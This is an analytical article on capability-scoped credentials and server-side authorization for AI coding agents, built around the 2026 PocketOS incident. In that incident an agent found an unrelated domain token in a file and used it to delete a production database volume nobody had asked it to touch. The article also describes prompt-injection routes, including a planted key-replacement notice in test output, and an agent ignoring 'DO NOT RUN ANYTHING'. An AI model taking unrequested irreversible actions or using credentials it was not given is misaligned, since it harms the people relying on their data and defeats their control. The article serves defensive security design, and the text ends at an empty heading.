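# Capability-scoped credentials, server-side enforcement and AI agents in developer environments

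## Credentials, server-side checks and agents on a developer's machine

A credential is a secret, such as an API token, password or SSH key, that a program presents to a service to gain access. Some credentials allow everything their owner is allowed to do. A capability-scoped credential permits only a listed set of actions, usually for a limited time, and the service checks each request against that list. This difference matters more now that developers use AI coding agents, in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's machine, because an agent can use any credentials it finds there.

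### One request, two decisions

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Suppose a developer named Dana rents a database and some web domains from a hosting company, and a program on her laptop sends the company's server this:

```
DELETE /databases/customers
Authorization: Bearer k7Qd-94xz
```

`DELETE /databases/customers` names an action and a resource. The string after `Bearer` is the credential. The server now has to establish who is calling, which is authentication: Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define it as verifying the identity of the person or outside agent who makes a request. It also has to decide whether this caller may do this thing to this resource, which is authorization. (The line that carries the credential has the name `Authorization`, although the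 server uses it for authentication. This has not helped anyone keep the terms apart.)

The server looks up the key and finds Dana's account, which completes authentication. It should then check whether the key has permission to delete `customers`. If it skips that check, it deletes the database because the key is valid. The same key could also be used to add a domain, read the invoices or remove the whole project, because the server accepts possession of the key as permission for everything on the account. Dana may have created the key for a script that only manages domains, and may even have labelled it "domains", but the server doesn't check the label. The software company PocketOS lost a database in April 2026 after an agent used a token meant for domains.

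Saltzer and Schroeder compare information under uniform protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. Their example of finer control is an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. Both are genuine employees who would pass any identity check, and they differ only in what they are authorized to do.

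`Bearer` means that the token works for whoever holds it, from any machine, with no further proof of identity, so the server in the example can verify only that the sender has Dana's string. Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified this defect in passwords, which a user has to expose in order to use. On a laptop, the secret is usually exposed in a file. Ganesan (2026), whose *Agent Authenticator* design gives agents their own keys, adds that services cannot tell an agent's actions from those of the human whose credential it uses.

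Server-side enforcement means that the service receiving a request checks whether the credential permits that exact action, whatever the caller intends or has heard from anyone else. Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles bear on it directly:

- *Complete mediation*: a system should check every access to every object, and should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed in between.
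- *Fail-safe defaults*: the rules should list what a caller may do and refuse the rest. A mistake in such a list shows up as a refused request, which somebody soon notices. A mistake in a list of forbidden things lets an access through, possibly for years.
- *Least privilege*: every program should run with the smallest set of privileges that its job needs.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

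The vocabulary for narrow permissions comes from operating systems, which had to let several people's programs share one computer. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object named on it. They contrast it with an access control list, in which a guard holds a list of authorized names. The key to a lock works like a ticket, while a shop clerk's list of credit customers works like an access control list. Tickets weaken accountability because the guard does not know how the presenter got one.

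For online services, "capability" has a looser meaning of permission to perform a named action on a named resource, such as "add a domain to project X". *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes several models that go by the name. In most working capability systems, the operating system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, and a program can pass one only to a program it can already reach. An API token behaves more like the paper's "capabilities as keys" model because it is a string that any holder can copy and give to anyone. Narrowing a token's permissions therefore limits what someone can do with a copy, but not who can get one.

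The opposite arrangement is ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for the people allowed through it. Their practical example is the Unix file system. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the user account the program runs under. Command-line tools that remember a login extend this arrangement across the network. Whoever types the command uses the stored authority without choosing it, and perhaps without knowing it is there.

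Attenuation means deriving a weaker credential from a stronger one, so that permissions can shrink but never grow. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give an exact version for coding agents. They write a capability as a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a kind of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a test on the arguments, for instance "the path lies under `src/`". A capability (*e*, φ′) is no broader than (*e*, φ) if

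∀*a*: φ′(*a*) ⇒ φ(*a*),

that is, if every argument that passes the new test would also have passed the old one. Permission to write anywhere under `src/` can shrink to permission to write `src/parser.py`, and no sequence of such steps leads back up.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies the idea to tokens that one agent passes to another. The child token keeps its parent's action and resource. Its call budget and expiry time cannot exceed the parent's (*b*′ ≤ *b* and *e*′ ≤ *e*), and it must allow strictly fewer further hand-overs (*d*′ < *d*), so every chain of delegation ends. Bouras and colleagues' rule narrows the set of files or commands, while this one restricts how often and how long an agent may act on the same target.

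A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX.

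Every check worked as designed. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using to open each file. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse to write to SYSX, because some user may have legitimate access to it. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file had fourteen boolean operators.

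His own answer is to combine the name of a thing and the permission to use it in a single capability. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to write to the output file. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability that would let the compiler write to it.

### An agent with full disk access

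A coding agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a harness, which is the ordinary program around the model. Bouras and colleagues describe a loop in which the model reads its context, meaning the transcript so far, and proposes a tool call with concrete arguments, such as which file to read or edit, or which command to run. The harness carries out the call and appends the result to the context, and the model then proposes the next call. Running a shell command can have by far the broadest effects of any tool call, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges.

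An agent has full disk access when its process can read every file that the developer's user account can read. This often happens without anyone choosing it, because a program that developers start from their own shell runs under their account. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most current agents receive a tool's full set of permissions, such as access to the whole file system, when access to a few project files would be enough.

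Ganesan lists what an agent can reach on a typical machine: an SSH key, a personal access token for the code host GitHub, a profile for a cloud provider's command-line tool, and a configuration file with a token for npm, the registry of JavaScript packages. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are installable bundles of written instructions and scripts. Skills that run locally can also reach environment variables, `.env` files and the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys. An installed skill has all the privileges of the process that hosts it, and nobody authorizes its access to each credential separately. The study uses an old term for this, ambient authority. Often the agent doesn't need to read a secret, because a logged-in command-line tool will attach it to the request.

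The agent also starts other programs, which makes it less clear what counts as part of the agent. A test run is the clearest example. The Python test runner pytest imports the project's own modules, so permission to run the tests is in effect permission to run any code in the repository. These subprocesses also run under the developer's account, and Ganesan points out that the agent's own safeguards do not monitor what they do.

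Then there is what the agent reads. Prompt injection is text that somebody plants in material an agent reads and that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* sets it apart from older attacks such as SQL injection, which exploit a flaw in a program's logic: prompt injection exploits the model's inability to distinguish the user's instructions from instructions embedded in data. Bouras and colleagues name five places in a repository from which such text can enter:

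- the README file,
- the instruction file that many harnesses load automatically,
- skill files,
- comments in source code,
- the output of commands.

In their opening example, the attack arrives through command output. A developer asks an agent to fix failing tests. A test fixture that an attacker has tampered with prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that replacing the key in `src/auth/keys.py` will restore the build. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can forge login tokens once the key is replaced. Nothing in the notice looks like an attack, and the target is an ordinary source file.

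Filtering out imperatives would not solve this, because a repository contains many legitimate ones. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about defences in general, noting that documentation in software repositories often contains real commands and that nobody has yet tested whether the proposed designs for separating instructions from data work in repositories.

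Hardy's compiler is closely analogous to the agent. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies his remark that the compiler "serves two masters" to the agent, whose masters are the human who installed it and whichever document or tool description it last retrieved. Bouras and colleagues locate the confusion in the harness, which applies the user's privileges to names the model chooses. The agent is the worse case because it takes direction from anything in its context, whereas the Tymshare compiler took a file name from a user in a defined slot.

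### Where a limit can sit

A developer who wants to keep an agent away from the production database can set that rule in several places, some better than others.

The easiest place to put a restriction is the prompt. An instruction there shares the context with all the other text the model reads, and whether the model follows it depends on how it processes all of that text. Model providers train their systems to distrust instructions from untrusted sources, and a separate classifier can screen incoming text. Bouras and colleagues grant that both reduce attacks, but each still makes a probabilistic decision about whether a piece of text is an instruction. Noyan (2026) points out in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that the attacker needs only one phrasing that the monitor misses.

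Code enforces the settings in the editor or the agent's configuration, so no one can argue their way past them. But these settings are stored in files that the agent can usually edit. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* treats an agent that can rewrite its own policy files or unload its guards as having already escaped control. Some settings files are also part of the project, so any contributor can change them.

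A check inside the harness can be much more reliable than either. CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, works out the permissions for a task from the user's request and the names of the project's files, before the agent has read any file contents. It stores them outside the model's context and checks every tool call against them. In the signing-key example, the part of the agent that runs the tests has no permission to edit source files, so the harness refuses the call prompted by the planted instruction. Bouras and colleagues note that this protection requires that the attacker cannot modify the harness and that every effect passes through it. An allowed command can still run untrusted code from the repository, so they say the process still needs a sandbox. The harness cannot stop a subprocess from opening its own connection to the hosting company, because doing so involves no tool call.

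The server runs on somebody else's machine, where it receives the request whichever process sent it, and no file on the laptop can alter its table of permissions. The advantage of server-side checks comes more from this separation than from any sophistication in the server. Classical capability systems could let a program hold its own credentials and attenuate them when it delegated work. Noyan argues that a language-model agent must not be trusted to do this, so scope has to be decided outside the agent.

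Server checks have gaps too. They can't stop an agent from deleting files on the laptop, because no server is involved. They can also pass a request that falls within the permission but is still wrong. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe an agent with proper authority to make payments that reads a doctored transaction record and sends money to the attacker. The declared purpose is valid, but the recipient comes from an untrustworthy source. A server could catch this if the permission named the allowed recipients, but not if it named only "payments".

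### The argument and its condition

The argument for narrow permissions checked by the server has several steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **Agents make mistakes, and text that they read can mislead them.** Support for this has to include harmful actions during ordinary work as well as staged attacks, and rates as well as single cases. One successful injection in a laboratory establishes only that the thing is possible.
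2. **Instructions do not bind agents reliably.** The relevant cases are those in which the agent had a clear prohibition in front of it and acted against it. An agent that did something nobody had thought to forbid shows a gap in the instructions, which is a different problem.
3. **An agent can use any credential that it can read.** This needs a look at how credentials actually work on developers' machines: whether a token found in a file is enough by itself, or whether the service also demands a second device or a key held in hardware. Of all the steps this is the one that engineering could make false.
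4. **Only the server receives every request to the resource it guards.** For a remote database this is close to true by definition. The evidence has to concern side doors, such as an older version of the API or a web console with weaker checks, and whether controls on the laptop really do miss requests.
5. **Therefore the server should check each request against narrow permissions.** The conclusion also assumes that services can express permissions narrow enough to matter, that developers will use them, and that the refusals stop harm without stopping too much of the work.

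*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* takes a similar position on agents. Explicit constraints should determine what an agent can do, regardless of what the model has been persuaded to do, and its permissions should depend on its task, so that a request to fix a failing test does not also grant write access to the release pipeline.

This holds only if the agent can't reach a broader credential. Suppose an agent is given a token that can only add domains, but an administrator's token is in a nearby configuration file that the agent can read. The server will enforce the scope of both tokens correctly, and the agent will still be able to do anything the administrator's token allows. The limit therefore has to apply to the agent's effective authority, which is everything it could do with all the credentials it can reach, including new ones it could create with them.

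Indirect access is easy to overlook, and the problem predates the web. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the rule about who has access, whether he can change the rule about who may change that rule, and so on. The same checks apply to a token that cannot delete a database but can issue new tokens, because one of those new tokens might be able to delete it.

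## PocketOS, April 2026: a token for domains that could delete a database

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company whose customers manage their systems through a web dashboard, a command-line tool and a public API. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted that database using a token that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created for adding and removing web domains. No attacker was involved. The token already allowed database deletion, so the agent didn't need to create a stronger one.

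### The deletion and the recovery

The fullest account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written the next day. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't describe further, and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk on which a hosted database keeps its files.

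To do that it needed a credential for Railway's API. Crane says that the agent went looking for one and found the domain token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request with this instruction in the body:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which every request goes to the same web address and names its operation in the body. A query reads data and a mutation changes it. This request named an operation and a volume, but no environment. The server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

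The volume's backups also disappeared from view. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so Crane concluded that they were gone. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

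Railway eventually restored the database in full, according to Abdelwahab in the company's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Financial Express reports in *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Railway keeps the backups that customers schedule and makes its own off-site copies in case of disasters such as hardware failure. The API call had triggered a cascading delete, which removes a record and everything attached to it, and this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab does not say which set of copies supplied the restored data. The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than Crane feared when he was writing, although his customers went without their recent records for at least one working day.

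### What Crane, Railway and the agent each contribute

Railway confirms the central facts: the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token had access to the whole account, and the API carried out a deletion on a production volume. These admissions are more credible because Railway had little to gain from making them.

Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the purpose of the token. He was well placed to know the token's purpose, since he created it. His post reproduces the command and the agent's later explanation, but not the log of what the agent read and ran before the deletion. Readers therefore can't check whether the agent decided to delete the volume and then searched for a key, as Crane says, or had already come across the key. Deliberately searching for a key would be more worrying than coming across one.

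The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it gave what he calls a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of details that a chatbot reports about itself. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes new text based on the transcript and the question, and Crane's question came after a disaster and invited an admission. The answer may describe what led to the call, or it may only fit the transcript. The claim that the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume depends on the confession, but the account of the command itself does not.

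Crane also uses the confession as proof that the agent knew its rules and broke them. However, the rule it quoted most fully forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control system, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a database volume through a hosting company's API is not a git command, and the agent extended the rule to cover the deletion only afterwards. Another apparent rule told it never to guess, which is hard to follow and harder to enforce. The incident is good evidence that an agent can do serious damage during ordinary work, and that a token from a file can be enough to do it if there is no second check, but it is weaker evidence that agents break clear prohibitions.

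Crane mentions a better example of that in passing. In December 2025, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane says a member of Cursor's team publicly attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan.

### Which Railway token would have refused the call

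Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limit by operation, environment or resource. He was right about operations, but Railway already offered tokens limited by environment or resource. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token-creation screen did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token that a customer can create in the dashboard:

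- An **account token** can do anything its owner may do, in every workspace the owner belongs to. A workspace is Railway's unit for an organization, with its own members and projects.
- A **workspace token** reaches everything in one workspace.
- A **project token** works in one environment of one project, for example the staging copy of a shop's website.

The fourth route is OAuth, a protocol that lets a user grant an outside application limited access through a consent screen. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, the user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and the application gets the powers of a viewer, a member or an admin there. These levels match the workspace roles described in Railway's *Workspaces*. A Member can create volumes and change a service's settings, including its custom domains, but can't delete volumes as an Admin can. A member-level grant therefore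 looks sufficient for Crane's domain work, and the server should have refused it permission to delete the volume.

The table applies these rules to the agent's call. The rules come from documentation of autumn 2026, and some details may have differed in April.

| Credential | What it reaches | Would the server have refused `volumeDelete`? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token (the kind used) | Everything Crane could do | No |
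| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | No, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token for production | Production only | Unclear: the documentation does not list permitted operations |
| Project token for staging | Staging only | Yes, if the volume belonged only to production; unclear if the two shared it |
| OAuth, workspace admin | The workspaces the user selects | No, if they included this one |
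| OAuth, workspace member | The workspaces the user selects | Yes, according to the role table |
| Token for domain changes only | Domains | Yes, but Railway does not offer one |

Railway limits project tokens by environment, but its documentation doesn't say which mutations they permit there. If they permit volume deletion, the limit protects a database only from tokens for other environments. The domains that customers visit normally point to production, so a project token for Crane's purpose would probably have been a production token, valid in the same environment as the database.

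Project tokens may also permit too little. In outbreakca's thread *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, another customer reports from experience that project tokens can't change a service's configuration and that a workspace token is the narrowest one that works. If that is right, a project token might have been unable to delete the volume, but also unable to manage the domains. A developer who was refused would then move up to a workspace token, which Railway's *Access groups* tells customers to treat as equivalent to admin access. Railway offers no ordinary token between the two for automation.

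The staging row depends on whether staging and production shared the volume, which neither Crane nor Railway has settled. Railway calls it a production volume, but the agent's explanation suggests that staging may have used it too. If so, a token for staging might legitimately have covered the volume, and the result would depend on how Railway wrote its check. The server would allow the deletion if it checked that the volume belonged to staging, but refuse if it checked that the volume belonged *only* to staging. Whether the volume was shared would not matter for a token limited to domain changes.

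Customers who want a narrower token might be able to get one by inviting a second user as a Member and creating the token from that user's account, since an account token can do only what its owner may do. A customer in mariocodesforfun's thread *API Token Read Only Access* suggests something similar with the Deployer role, which is even narrower. According to the role table, a Member's token should not be able to delete a volume. It could still change or delete every environment variable in the workspace's projects, which is more access than a domain script needs.

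### Railway's changes

Railway changed the deletion process first. Its *Changelog #0288* announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting backups, and he promises to revisit the screen where customers create tokens.

He also recommends Railway's remote MCP server, which offers Railway's functions to AI agents as a fixed list of tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share. The agent's program then receives a short-lived token, so no long-lived key has to stay on disk. Crane notes that Railway was already promoting the server the day before the incident. Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he claims that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", because they limit only the requests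 that go through that server. The agent at PocketOS had a shell and a token, and it called the API directly.

In May 2026 Railway listed seven tools for the server and described only the browser login. By December it listed several dozen, including tools to delete backups and reset database passwords. The default connection now runs through the command-line tool and reuses the developer's stored login, with the browser login as an alternative. An agent on the same machine can also run the command-line tool, so a short token lifetime does more to protect against someone who copies the token than to restrain the agent.

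Railway marks the destructive tools but relies on the client, the program on the developer's side, to detect the mark and ask for confirmation. A version of the server that runs locally can remove volumes after it shows a preview and receives the setting `confirm: true`, which an agent can supply by itself. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent to a phone.

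Railway has not added per-operation permissions, as far as its documentation shows. In November 2026 it still listed only the token types above. The August version of its machine-readable API description lists OAuth permissions for signing in, the three role levels, notifications and SSH keys, but none for domains or volumes. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token to keep an agent from deleting production data. Another customer answered that Railway has none and suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS had already tried relying on instructions. In November, Railway gave workspace administrators a list of all workspace tokens and a way to revoke them (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). This will help companies find forgotten tokens, but it doesn't limit what the tokens they keep can do.

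Railway already has much of what is needed. Its server distinguishes between creating a volume and deleting one when it checks a person's role, and it can make similar distinctions for some tokens. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 complained that a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee explained that the refusal came from a check on OAuth permissions, so the token had to be an OAuth token. Personal API tokens, he added, "bypass that check entirely". He suggested creating a personal token or getting an OAuth token with admin permission. The server had correctly refused a dangerous operation, but the customer took the refusal for a fault. Both suggested fixes were broader credentials, although the customer had asked in the same post for tokens that permit only a list of named mutations.

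Other companies sell something close to this. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists permissions that combine a type of resource with an action, such as reading account details. Lachlan, in *Read-only mode for GraphQL API tokens*, describes tokens at the software-building service Buildkite that can run queries but not mutations, with the server rejecting a mutation before any of its code runs. Buildkite's API also uses GraphQL, so the format is no obstacle. A read-only token would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, but it would also have been useless for adding domains. (The technical means of limiting a token to particular operations, such as macaroons, are a separate matter.)

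In October 2026 an attacker exploited a similar weakness inside Railway's own systems. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker partially escaped from an isolated software build and stole a credential from the machine that ran it. Railway intended this credential only for completing builds, such as by uploading the finished product. But an internal system that scheduled build tasks accepted it as that of a trusted client, and the attacker used it to read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. Like Crane's token, the build credential had a narrow purpose that its owner understood but the receiving system did not enforce.

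### What an undo can and cannot do

A 48-hour recovery period would have made the PocketOS deletion a much smaller problem. Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he could have restored the volume himself. Being able to undo a deletion also helps when narrow permissions can't prevent the mistake. For example, an agent that clears out old volumes needs permission to delete volumes, and it may choose the wrong one.

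But the recovery period covers only certain operations. Someone with an account token can still change a production setting or redeploy a service, and restoring a volume does not undo the effects. Data can also be lost without anyone deleting a volume. Applications often keep their database's address and password in an environment variable, and an agent that can read this variable can connect to the database directly and delete its tables. Railway's API then receives no deletion request, and the volume remains with an empty database on it, so the customer would need a backup to recover the data.

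Undoing an action also cannot make a leaked secret private again. In the October attack, the intruder obtained and decrypted customer variables from at most 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker wanted keys for AI services, to resell access to them. In response, Railway invalidated every user session and token. Each affected customer also had to assume the attacker had copied any password or key among those variables. Narrower credentials would have reduced what the attacker could read.

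The length of the period also matters. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, and a 48-hour period starting then would end on Sunday afternoon. Crane had customers at rental counters on Saturday, so he could hardly have missed the deletion. A company that closes for the weekend might not discover it until Monday morning, after the period had ended.

Abdelwahab describes Railway's principle as putting the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. That is good design for people and agents, but a token for managing domains should not be able to start even a reversible deletion.

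### Who was to blame

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they lie in its architecture and affect all its customers. Railway's defence is that its API worked as it always had, running the operation that an authenticated caller named. Automated deployment scripts depend on this behaviour, and the server treated the agent's request like one of theirs. But Abdelwahab grants that agents strain the assumptions behind the API and that tokens should have scopes matched to the task.

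Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was less careful in his first response. Crane quotes him as writing that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals for it. Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Railway runs them on its own assistant, so they had no bearing on a request from another company's agent. The only relevant safeguard on Railway's side was the API's permission check, which the token passed.

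Some of the press put more weight on PocketOS's choices. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that PocketOS ran the agent against live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Crane's account contradicts this: he had assigned the agent a staging task and did not know that the domain token could touch a database. But the agent could still reach production. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a readable file, and it had no recent backup outside Railway, although Crane himself says that real backups belong somewhere separate from the data. Railway's *Lock down production project* now tells customers that production automation should almost never use the broadest token.

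The case against Cursor rests on its advertising. Crane cites documentation that promises guardrails to stop commands that could alter or destroy production environments. The command here was an ordinary web request. To block it, the editor would have had to recognize `volumeDelete` as destructive in Railway's API, and ideally identify the volume's environment. Cursor could ask the user to approve every request that leaves the machine, but this would cause many interruptions. It can't be expected to interpret every operation at every host, whereas each host can interpret its own. This supports Crane's conclusion that system prompts are only advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and its token system.

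He leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. Deleting the volume would have been a bad decision even if the volume had belonged to staging, because nobody had asked for it and the agent could have reported the mismatch and stopped. Better training might make such decisions rarer. PocketOS could also have prevented this loss by deleting one file. But only Railway could offer its customers a token limited to managing domains, and in April customers could not create one. On that point, the largest share of the blame belongs to the API design.

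### How often agents use credentials that nobody gave them

PocketOS is a single case, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. Calculating a rate would require knowing in how many sessions an agent met an obstacle and could reach a credential meant for something else, and in how many of those it used the credential. Neither Crane nor Railway gives these figures. Abdelwahab writes that agents which make a mistake tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse, but he offers no data for this. Crane lists several other incidents involving Cursor, including one in which a user lost a dissertation while looking for duplicate articles. These involved unwanted deletions and ignored instructions, and he does not report that the agent had found a credential in any of them.

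Public reports are also a poor basis for an estimate because they overrepresent disasters. If an agent borrows a token from an unrelated file and repairs a build, nobody has a reason to write a post, and the developer may never notice. The hosting company can't easily count these cases either because, as Ganesan noted, it cannot tell an agent's requests from the developer's own. The agent's log on the developer's side would help, since it records the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. A laboratory could measure the behaviour by placing an unrelated token near a blocked task and counting how often the agent uses it. The results would still depend heavily on how the task was set up, since an agent that has no other way to finish may behave differently from one that can easily ask for help.

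## Macaroons and OAuth: how a server checks a narrow permission

To refuse a volume deletion requested with a token meant for domains, a server has to check what the token permits. The token can carry its permissions in a form its holder cannot broaden, or the server can keep a record of them and look it up when the token arrives. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) proposed at Google as an improvement on browser cookies and other bearer tokens, carry their own restrictions. OAuth tokens traditionally refer to permissions that a server granted and recorded, although many now contain a signed copy of those permissions.

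### A token that carries its restrictions

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short string, used here as a signature. Anyone with the key can compute the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key or work out the key from it.

The issuer keeps a secret root key, *K*. It signs the token's identifier with *K*, then uses the resulting signature as the key for signing the first restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat. The signature on each caveat is the key for signing the next.

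Suppose that Dana's hosting company used macaroons, and that she wanted a script to add domains to her project `shop` for one afternoon:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 5812")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "project = shop")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = add-domain")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 24 April 2026, 18:00")
```

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the three restrictions in plain text and the last signature, `s3`. It doesn't contain *K* or the earlier signatures. The company could issue the token in this form, or issue a broader one and let Dana's software add the restrictions.

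At 15:00 the script asks to add a domain. The server uses the identifier to find *K*, recomputes the chain from the text in the token and compares the result with `s3`. If they match, the list of restrictions is intact, and the server tests each restriction against the request. Now suppose an agent finds the same token and sends the call from the PocketOS incident, `volumeDelete`, for a volume in the same project:

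| Check | Add a domain to `shop` at 15:00 | `volumeDelete` in `shop` at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed signature equals `s3` | Passes | Passes |
| `project = shop` | Passes | Passes |
| `operation = add-domain` | Passes | **Fails** |
| `time < 24 April 2026, 18:00` | Passes | Passes |
| Result | Server adds the domain | Server refuses |

The signature is valid in both cases because the token is genuine. Only the restriction on operations stops the deletion, so a macaroon limited only to one project and one afternoon would have allowed it. The server would also have to look up which project the volume belonged to before it could test the first restriction, because the PocketOS request named a volume but no project.

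### Why a holder can add a restriction but not remove one

To narrow the token further, Dana's software computes `s4 = HMAC(s3, "domain = shop.example")`, adds the new restriction to the list and replaces `s3` with `s4`. It can do this without *K* and without contacting the hosting company.

The agent cannot remove a restriction without invalidating the token. If it deletes the line about operations, the server will compute `HMAC(s1, "time < ...")`, which doesn't equal `s3`. To make a signature that matches the shortened list, the agent would need `s1`, which it cannot derive from `s3`. Even to drop the last restriction, it would need `s2`. Adding `operation = delete-volume` would produce a token that permits nothing, because the server requires every restriction to hold and no request both adds a domain and deletes a volume.

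This satisfies the definition of attenuation from Bouras and colleagues in a particularly simple way. If φ is the old test on a request and ψ is the added restriction, the new test is φ ∧ ψ, and

(φ ∧ ψ) ⇒ φ

for any ψ whatsoever. The server never has to work out whether the new permission is narrower than the old one.

The guarantee does not help if the agent can also read the broader token from which Dana derived this one.

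Macaroons also start from full authority and subtract from it, which fits poorly with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what a caller may do and refuse the rest. A macaroon with no restrictions permits everything. Ptacek (2024), in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an account of how the hosting company Fly.io adopted the design, calls it a "god-mode token" and advises servers not to honor it. Birgisson and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a storage service that has only ever allowed reading adds a delete operation. Old macaroons that limit which files the holder may access, but not which operations the holder may perform, would now allow deletion. The service therefore has to refuse the new operation to old tokens, or tie each token to a version of the service from the start.

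### Restrictions that another service has to confirm

A restriction can also require proof from someone else. Birgisson and colleagues consider these restrictions, called third-party caveats, their main innovation. For example, Dana might have a token for deleting old volumes and want a colleague to approve each use.

1. Her software picks a random key, *r*, and adds a caveat with two encrypted parts. Only the approval service can decrypt the first, which contains *r* and the condition to check. The second contains *r* alone, encrypted with the macaroon's current signature, so the hosting company can recover it while recomputing the chain.
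2. Before using the token, the holder sends the first part to the approval service.
3. If the colleague agrees, the service issues a second macaroon whose chain starts from *r*. It may be valid for only a minute.
4. The holder binds the second macaroon to the first, so that no other server can reuse it, and sends both with the request. The hosting company checks both chains.

The hosting company doesn't need to contact the approval service or know what the condition was. Ptacek describes a Slack bot that acts as an approver, although Fly.io's platform has no connection to Slack. This could provide the kind of confirmation Crane asked for, as long as the approval happens on a device the agent doesn't control.

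### OAuth scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

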